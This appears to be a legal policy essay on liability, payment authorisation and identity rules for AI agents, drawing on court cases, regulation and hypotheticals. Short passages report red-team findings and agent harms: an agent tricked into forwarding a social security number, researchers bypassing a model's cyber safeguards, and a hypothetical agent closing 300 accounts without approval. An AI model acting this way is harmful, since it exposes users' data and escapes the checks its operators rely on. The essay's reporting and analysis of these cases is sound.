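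The result changes if the agent spends €260. If the bank had agreed to enforce the €200 limit, Ana could argue in the EU or the UK that she never authorised the payment, and the bank would have to refund it. If the limit existed only in her chat with the agent, the bank could reply that she had let the agent use her card. The official commentary on US debit rules is harsher on the consumer. If she gives someone access to her account, she is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. The commentary's examples are relatives and colleagues, and it is unsettled whether the rule extends to a company's AI agent.

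If an honest seller had described road shoes correctly and the agent had misread the listing, payment law would give Ana almost no protection. In the EU and the UK she could still return most online purchases within 14 days. In the United States she would usually depend on the shop's returns policy.

The agent's provider doesn't bear the loss in any of the six rows. Ana may have a claim against the provider under their contract or general liability law, but no payment rule makes the provider refund her first. The provider may also have earned money from the sale. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI introduced a 4% transaction fee for purchases through ChatGPT in early 2026. On shoes costing €180, that would be €7.20.

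Experts disagree about whether this calls for new law. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility, but that practical proof of delegated authority is missing. The American law firm Fenwick is less confident, and warns in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that consumer protection laws built around human decisions may not suit payments by agents. The shoe example gives some support to both views. Better evidence would show whether the seller lied or the agent spent too much, but it would not settle who pays when the agent picks badly within its limits.

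### How signed mandates record an instruction

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this kind of evidence. It turns a customer's instruction into a mandate, a digital record that she signs with a key on her device, much as the login service signed the token for Ana's train ticket.

If Ana is present when the agent finds the shoes, the seller first signs a cart mandate that lists the item, the price and the payee. Ana reads it on her phone and signs it too. Her approval therefore covers a specific purchase, much as two-factor approval requires. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved.

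If Ana wants the agent to buy the shoes while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate in advance. In the first published version of AP2, the mandate contains an expiry time and a written description of what the agent understands her to want. It can also limit the purchase to certain sellers or products and require that the item be refundable. The seller then signs the cart, and the payment mandate shows that Ana was not present. A seller that is unsure whether its product fits the description can require her to confirm.

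With these records, an investigator could distinguish several versions of the dispute:

- If the signed cart lists trail shoes in size 39 for €180, the agent followed the instruction, and the seller has signed a false description.
- If the cart lists road shoes, the seller was honest and the agent chose badly.
- If the price is €260, the agent exceeded the limit, and whoever was supposed to check the limit failed to do so.

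Davidovic and Tourpe see mandates as a way to base authorisation on the user's explicit consent rather than the model's inference. They would separate the agent's unpredictable searching and choosing from the approval of payments, which would follow fixed rules. Such rules can easily check that €180 is less than €200, but not whether a pair of shoes is suitable for trails. The rail seller's checks would likewise have missed a ticket to the wrong Frankfurt.

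According to Davidovic and Tourpe, Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's agent programmes concentrate on registering agents and distinguishing them from malicious bots. The card schemes give an agent a network token in place of the card number. If an agent leaks its token, the token is much less useful to a thief than Ana's card details. AP2 is mainly about proving what the customer asked for, so the approaches can work together. Mastercard was one of AP2's backers at its launch.

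The card schemes have an advantage in disputes because banks and sellers have already agreed to follow their chargeback rules. AP2 is an open technical standard and has no such rules. It does not settle who pays for a bad choice, whether the agent's provider must help with a refund, or how long each company must keep the mandates. Those matters depend on scheme rules and contracts. In Ana's case, the most important contract is probably the standard terms she accepted when she signed up for the agent.

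More than 60 organisations, including American Express and PayPal, backed AP2 when Google announced it, but a company can support a standard without letting customers pay with it. Davidovic and Tourpe say that adoption of agents in payments is early and still limited, with most products helping people to find and compare goods. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a record of an August meeting at the law firm, notes that no clearly scalable initiative had yet emerged to drive the change. Leda Glyptis, a financial services adviser, told the Signicat webinar that a major payments company had expected AI to handle 33% of payment initiation and financial onboarding by the end of 2026, which did not happen.

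### Can an official identity carry authority?

A mandate is only as reliable as the link between the signing key and Ana. Governments could strengthen that link because they already verify people's identities. According to Biometric Update, however, the World Bank has found that national digital identity systems can authenticate the person who approves an action but cannot yet confirm that the action falls within an agent's authority. The World Bank proposes that every grant of authority record much the same details as Ana's ticket token, and whether the holder may pass the authority on. Permission to compare savings accounts would then not count as permission to open one.

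The EU's Digital Identity Wallet could provide part of this. It is a phone app that holds a person's official identity and other verified credentials, such as a driving licence, and lets her sign documents. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one by the end of 2026, and banks will have to accept it for two-factor approval about a year later. Ana could then sign an instruction to her agent with an identity that any European bank would recognise.

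Under the regulation, approved issuers must also be able to check powers and mandates to represent a person or company against official records. This would help Ana's brother prove that he holds her power of attorney. But the wallets belong to people and organisations. A wallet could therefore identify the company that runs the agent, but would not by itself identify the agent's session or show whether a €180 purchase was within its instructions.

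In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate European Business Wallet, which would let a company prove its identity, sign documents and manage who may act for it. If the proposal became law, a shoe seller could check that an agent was acting for a registered company, and the agent could check that a registered company ran the shop. Checking the shop might have helped Ana more, although a dishonest seller can also register a company.

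The United Kingdom relies on certified private companies to check facts such as a person's identity, age or right to work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave legal backing to a register of these digital verification services. Registration shows that a provider met the government's standards for those checks, but not what a customer has permitted an agent to do. In October 2026 UK Finance, the trade association for British banks and payment firms, called for clearer digital verification rules. Liang (2026), in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*, connects the call with new questions about authorisation, delegation, liability and trust. British banks have a financial reason to want answers, since they may have to refund Ana whether she paid by credit card or by transfer.

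### What customers say they would delegate

Signicat, which would profit if banks bought more identity checks, surveyed European consumers about using AI to apply for financial products. Biometric Update reports that 65% welcomed AI in a supporting role and 44% trusted it to compare and recommend products. Only 15% would trust it to use their digital identity, and 14% would let it sign an application or contract.

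About 20% of respondents were comfortable with AI applying for a savings account on their behalf, but only 6% would let it open one from start to finish. Only 13% were comfortable with AI applying for a mortgage. Meanwhile, 79% of providers said they were prepared for applications by AI, so many may be ahead of customer demand.

In Signicat's survey, 39% of people said having final approval would make them more comfortable. That preference fits AP2's cart mandate better than an intent mandate signed the night before. It may change with practice, though. Programmers gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience, and few of the people Signicat surveyed are likely to have used an agent to open a bank account.

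The survey also found that 43% believed the AI provider would be liable if an application went wrong. In a separate survey of American adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, 65% would hold the agent's company responsible for fraud. The questions differ, and both companies benefit from public concern about agents, but the answers suggest that many customers expect protection from a company that payment law does not require to refund them. Glyptis warned at the webinar that customers may assume existing payment protections apply when an agent acts for them.

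### May a shop refuse an agent that its own customer sent?

Even with a valid mandate and a willing bank, an agent needs access to the shop. Amazon has been in a court dispute with Perplexity, an American AI company, over such access. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that shops at the user's request. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Identifying the assistant as an agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so.

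Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted a temporary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, even though customers had permitted its assistant to use their accounts. The appeal court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

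On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). It held that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly, and the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" under the statute. Amazon had cited a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges replied that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it.

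The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so the court resolved any doubt in favour of the defendant. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. This concern is the most persuasive part of the ruling for Ana, who would risk committing a federal crime under that interpretation if she asked software to buy shoes.

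The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, or whether closer control over the assistant would count as access. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The ruling therefore protects an agent's provider from one kind of lawsuit, on these facts, but does not give customers a right to send an agent.

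Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the company's request to block Perplexity AI, Konnath reported on 19 August (*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, with a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions its customers had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment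 methods.

The lower court has since allowed part of the amended case to continue. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported from a hearing on 20 November that the judge thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove them. The August ruling concerned a browser running on the user's own computer, so a version that worked differently could lead to a different result.

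For now, an American shop can ban agents in its terms and try to block them, but it may not be able to use hacking law against the company that supplied the agent. Amazon compares itself to restaurants, which can decide whether to appear in a food delivery app. It also has commercial reasons to block outside agents. Perplexity says in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which Davidovic and Tourpe describe as completing purchases on other companies' websites.

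The dispute gives companies that supply agents a reason to conceal them. Banks and card schemes need an agent to identify itself so that they can check its mandate, but a shop can easily block an agent that identifies itself. EU and British law avoid this conflict for payment accounts. With a customer's consent, a licensed payment firm can start a payment from her bank account, and the bank may refuse only for justified reasons such as suspected fraud. In return, the firm must identify itself to the bank. If the firm causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the firm. Shops have no comparable general duty to admit a customer's agent, and most companies that supply shopping agents have not had to accept comparable liability.

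## Who is answerable, and who pays, when an automated action does harm?

Payment law has few rules for companies that supply agents, so a person harmed by an agent has to rely on the general law of contract, negligence, discrimination and defective products. Who must explain what happened, who must compensate her and whom the state can punish are separate questions, and the answers can differ. For example, the Dutch fine punishes Uber, but the money does not go to the drivers. A driver who lost a month's earnings has to bring his own claim to recover them, even if Uber explains what happened.

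### The company that answered for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

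British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided Moffatt's small claim against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The C$650.88 was the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost at the reduced fare.

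It was easy to find Air Canada careless because the airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. A company with more at stake would bring test results and argue that it had taken reasonable care despite one wrong answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the case, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the chatbot only gave information and the airline's staff refused the refund.

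### California bars one defence

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, takes the same position as the tribunal in the Air Canada case. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), describes the law, known as AB 316, as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes. The law's definition of AI is broad enough to include credit scoring software as well as agents.

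AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. According to a California Senate analysis, Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and a claimant still has to prove that lack of care. Defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

If a lender's AI agent emails an applicant's medical letter to her employer, the lender cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that no careful lender would have foreseen the email. That argument relies on much the same facts, but it requires the court to examine what the lender knew and did. It should also get weaker over time, because each published incident makes it harder for the next defendant to claim surprise.

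### Suing the supplier instead of the employer

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, an American human resources supplier, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, claiming that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled.

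American discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" in this legal sense means someone who acts for another, with or without AI. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday.

At the hearing, the judge asked about a supplier that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it without telling employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be. The judge said that the agency theory closes this gap.

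She also distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision. The more a supplier's product decides, the easier it becomes to treat the supplier as the employer's agent. Mobley's complaint quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, so a supplier's marketing can support a claim against it.

The latest substantive ruling came on 22 June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the judge let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its Californian headquarters. Under that law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were liable. The judge dismissed one applicant's new race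 claim and struck out a new theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because she had not given the applicants permission to add either.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a group even without intent. Workday denies the claims and says its customers keep full control of hiring.

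The applicants rely heavily on statistics. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports their claim that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain a result like that, but the difference in rejection rates could still be small. If Workday's customers rejected 80% of one million applications from one group and 81% of one million from another, that one-point gap would be about 18 standard deviations. The court will need to know the rejection rates, and whether qualifications or the choice of jobs explain the gap.

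The applicants now want to sue as a class that could include millions of people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently, and that most never used one of the three disputed features. The judge plans a hearing on the class in March 2027. If Workday wins, the applicants would have to sue separately, and few people could afford that for one lost job application. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts suggest such lawsuits are rare because many applicants do not know that employers use AI.

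### When software makes a contract

An AI agent can commit the person it acts for to a contract. If Ana's agent buys shoes, she owes the price even if she never saw the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Singapore and Australia have similar rules on automated messages.

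Responsibility is harder to settle when the automated action was a mistake. In April 2017 a technical fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off the market prices that the trading firm B2C2's software normally used. The software fell back on a price that its programmer had set in advance and sold the firm's Ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to cancel them.

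A party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. Because software cannot have this kind of knowledge, the judges in *Quoine v B2C2* asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's error. This method works for a program that follows fixed rules, such as this one, where the programmer chose the fallback price, but it works poorly for an AI agent, which may settle on a price that nobody chose.

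The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 that countries can enact. It normally attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system. However, the other party may not rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. If a car dealer's AI sales agent agreed to sell a €20,000 car for €200, the buyer could hardly enforce the sale, but if the agent agreed to €18,500, the dealer would have to honour it. Businesses that use agents would therefore bear the cost of ordinary bad bargains.

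### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) entitles a person injured by a defective product to compensation, even if she has no contract with its maker and cannot prove that the maker was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985, explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

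A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, how the product interacts with other products, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

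Suppose a home heating agent misreads a calendar, decides that the owner is away and turns off the boiler in January. A pipe bursts and floods the flat. The owner must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help her:

- If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
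- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Makers of AI agents are likely to argue this, because nobody can predict everything a language model will do. The argument's success may depend on whether a court treats the defect as one strange output or as the known tendency of such models to produce strange outputs.

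If several companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any of them. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to her in its terms and conditions.

The directive's greatest limit is that it covers only certain harms: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. If the heating agent floods the flat, the owner can claim for her carpets, lost photographs and resulting expenses. If an agent cancels her home insurance by mistake, she cannot claim under the directive, because financial loss alone is not a listed harm. The same applies to a wrongly refused loan, a discriminatory job rejection or a frozen bank account. Most of the automated actions that worry bank customers and job applicants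 are therefore outside the directive, although national law may still provide a claim.

### Three hundred closed accounts

Suppose an online bank in the EU uses an agent to keep its customer records in order. An employee types: "Close the accounts of customers who have not renewed their ID." Overnight the agent closes 300 accounts whose owners had renewed on time. Four parties shaped the instruction that the agent carried out:

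- The employee wrote a sentence that any colleague would have understood.
- The bank stored documents that arrived by post in a second system, which the agent could not read. It also allowed closures without approval or a daily limit.
- The company that built the agent had given it a standing instruction to treat a missing record as "not done".
- The developer of the language model had trained it to finish tasks with few questions.

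If any one of them had acted differently, the 300 accounts might have stayed open. The customers lose an average of €200 each in fees and missed payments, or €60,000 in all.

The bank must explain the closures to its customers, because it is the controller of their data and they have no direct relationship with the builder or the developer. To do so, it needs records that link the employee's sentence, the missing document and the closure. Guda and colleagues found that their own customer-check system logged the agents' tool use, but the logs could not be traced to the cases concerned. With the same gap in its records, the bank could be unable to tell a customer why it closed her account.

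The bank is also the most likely to pay. EU payment law generally requires a bank to give two months' notice before ending an open-ended payment account contract, so a customer whose account is closed without that notice can claim breach of contract without showing who was careless. If the closure was also an unlawful automated decision, the GDPR gives her a right to compensation, and the bank is exempt only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

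Claims against the other parties usually require proof of fault, which is hard to establish here. The builder can point to its manual, which described the treatment of missing records and explained how to change it. The developer can argue that most customers would have no use for a model that stopped to ask about every gap. The bank can show that it chose a reputable product and tested it. If a court finds each choice reasonable, nobody was at fault, even though the choices together harmed 300 people. In many countries, including England and Germany, a customer would also struggle to win a negligence claim for purely financial loss against a company she had no dealings with.

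Cost is another obstacle. If an expert charges €15,000 to examine the agent, a customer suing alone would pay 75 times what she lost. Even if all 300 customers sued together, the fee would be a quarter of what they could win.

| Party | Must explain to the customer? | Likely to compensate her? | Who could punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No, but the AI Act requires it to document the model for the builder | Only with proof of fault, or for harms the product directive covers | The European Commission, for breaches of the AI Act's rules on general models |
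| Agent builder | Usually not | The same as the developer | Few authorities, unless the agent is high-risk |
| Bank | Yes | Yes, under its contract | Data protection and banking supervisors |
| Employee | Only to the bank | Normally not, because the employer pays | The bank, through discipline |

After paying the customers, the bank can try to recover the money from the builder, and the builder from the developer, but contracts normally limit how much they can recover. If the bank pays the builder €24,000 a year and their contract caps liability at one year's fees, the bank bears at least €36,000 of the loss. A small bank has little chance of negotiating a higher cap with a large AI company, so the division of the loss depends more on bargaining power than on who could have prevented the mistake.

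The directive on defective products would help only some of the 300. Customers could use it if they developed diagnosed depression or if their stored personal documents disappeared with the account. They could claim against the builder and, if the model was defective, against its developer.

### The directive that the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive's main measures would have lowered evidence requirements for claimants, let courts demand evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions.

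The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The announcement followed a Paris summit where the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, although Poland had wanted to continue work on it while chairing the Council.

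The proposal would have helped the 300 customers less than its name suggests. Courts would have presumed a link between a party's fault and what the AI did, but the claimant normally had to establish the fault first. If each of the four parties had acted reasonably, there would have been no fault to link to the closures. The disclosure rules applied to high-risk systems, and an agent that closes bank accounts may not be one. The proposal would have been more useful to someone like Mobley in Europe, because recruitment software is high-risk and the supplier and the employers hold the evidence.

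### Singapore divides the work in advance

Singapore has concentrated on assigning duties before anything goes wrong. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published on 22 January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

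The framework divides responsibility between people inside the organisation and its outside suppliers. Senior leaders decide what agents may do. Product teams design, test and monitor them, security staff protect them, and employees follow the rules for using them. The organisation should set out the duties of model developers, agent providers and tool suppliers in its contracts with them. It should also identify which actions a person must approve, such as those that are hard to undo.

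In the bank's case, leaders would have decided whether an agent could close accounts, and the product team would have tested what it did when a record was missing. Someone would probably have found the second document system. However, the framework is voluntary and gives customers no right to compensation. It leaves the deploying organisation mainly answerable for the agent, whatever its contracts provide. This is practical for customers, who know their bank and not its suppliers, but the deploying organisation may understand the model less well than its suppliers do.

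### Bank supervisors and named managers

The United Kingdom can also hold individual managers to account. Under its senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm must make named people responsible for each main part of its business. A regulator can fine or ban a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in her area and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator does not have to prove that she understood the software or knew about the 300 accounts.

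The best example so far is a failure at TSB, a British bank, that did not involve AI. In April 2018 the bank moved its customer records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank obtained adequate assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who relied on a supplier's sales presentation when giving an AI agent permission to close accounts would be in a similar position.

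What counts as reasonable steps is less clear for an agent. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the regulator to publish guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and managers' responsibility when firms use AI.

That position is shifting. Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, published a review of AI in consumer finance on 6 July 2026. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times the regulator would need more powers. He also asked the government to consider whether its rules should cover people's use of general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a customer asks a general chatbot to manage her savings and it makes a costly mistake, there may be no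 regulated firm, and so no senior manager, to answer for it, and only the government and Parliament can change this.

Under guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators had since 2011 expected banks to keep a list of their models and have independent staff test and challenge them. Guda and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI because they "are novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must manage these systems under their general risk rules instead.

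In the fraud example, the new guidance could cover the detector that scores payments but leave out the agent that freezes accounts based on those scores. The regulators have a reasonable argument that methods for testing a fixed formula do not suit an agent that may act differently each time. But the exclusion leaves banks without a shared standard for the agent. Supervisors can still intervene if a bank operates unsafely, though they would have to argue each case from general principles.

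In May 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2023 guidance on credit refusals by AI, in which it had warned lenders not to tick standard reasons on a form unless they were accurate. As Guda and colleagues point out, lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty is in the regulation itself, which did not change.

### Can the law deter software?

Legal penalties work partly by making people careful in advance. Rees Davies and Perriment argue that this does not work with agents, which have "no fear of bankruptcy or prison" and no reputation to protect. They describe an employee at a payment company whose new customer has perfect documents but gives answers that do not quite fit them. She stops, though no procedure requires it, because she can imagine the consequences, whereas an agent stops only where someone has built in a reason to.

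In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts and control of computers. One agent refused to reveal a social security number, but when asked to forward the email that contained it, the agent did. An employee who feared dismissal would probably have seen that the two requests had the same effect. The researchers were trying to cause failures, so the study does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

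One reply is that the law can penalise the companies that build and use an agent instead of trying to deter the agent itself. Those companies can change its permissions, test it or switch it off. In the Workday ruling, Judge Lin quoted an earlier decision which reasoned that an employer that has paid damages for an employee's discrimination will quickly correct the employee. A company can correct an agent more thoroughly, since one change applies to every copy. Knight Capital failed to control its software despite having every reason to do so, but a penalty could address that kind of failure.

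Companies respond to penalties only if they expect to pay them. Suppose a €20,000 safeguard would have prevented the €60,000 of harm the bank caused. If only 30 of the 300 customers complain, the bank pays €6,000 and is €14,000 better off without the safeguard. A regulator could correct this by ordering the bank to compensate everyone affected, including people who never complained. Good logs make that practical because the bank can find all 300 accounts in minutes. The threat of such an order is much weaker against a start-up with no money or someone nobody can identify.

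Rees Davies and Perriment are still right that something is lost. A company that fears a penalty will write rules for likely mistakes, but it cannot write rules for cases it did not imagine. The employee's hesitation covered some of those cases at no cost to the company. Penalties can lead a bank to set a daily limit on closures, which would have stopped the agent after, say, 20 accounts, but they cannot reproduce the hesitation of an employee who notices that many loyal customers have suddenly stopped sending their documents.

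### Legal personality

Some lawyers have asked whether an AI system could be a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider eventually giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". The Commission did not propose it, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that it was unnecessary. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality in a discussion paper as one possible answer to gaps in liability, but did not recommend it.

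Idaho and Utah already prohibit legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would do the same and keep responsibility with owners and developers. Rees Davies and Perriment state that their argument does not imply a separate legal status for agents.

Legal personality for the agent would help the 300 customers only if the agent had assets or insurance. Otherwise, a court could order it to pay €60,000 and the customers would receive nothing, while the bank argued that the agent was the right defendant. A law could require each agent to carry insurance, but it could equally require the bank to carry it, and then the customers would not need the agent to be a person.

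## Should proof of identity be required before an AI system may be used or may act?

Courts and regulators can penalise only people and organisations they can find, so some governments and companies want proof of identity before an AI system does anything. This can mean three requirements. A user check makes people prove who they are before they can use a powerful model. Agent registration links each agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. Proof of being human shows a website that a person is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who. A security researcher might face a user check when she signs up for a model, an online shop might ask for her agent's registration, and a discussion forum might ask her to prove that she is human.

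### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

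Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An email address and a payment card do not show a person's citizenship, and an internet address shows at most where she is. Passports would not have been enough either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules do not treat lawful residents as foreign, so a French citizen settled permanently in Ohio could have kept her access. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that companies had built such models into internal tools and agents. Those companies might have had to identify the person behind each automated request as well as each login.

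The directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its view that the government had overstated the threat.

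The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Because the department withdrew the controls a week later, the court may never decide whether the directive was lawful.

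On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models for testing, report serious bypasses promptly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said this blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

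None of these terms involved checking anyone's nationality. The problem was a flaw that an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one, and Anthropic dealt with it by changing the safeguards. The episode shows that a company that does not check its users' nationality cannot obey an order based on nationality, but it is weak evidence that such a check would have made the model safer. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane notes that the department's letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. If the department reimposed them now, Anthropic might have to switch the models off for everyone again.

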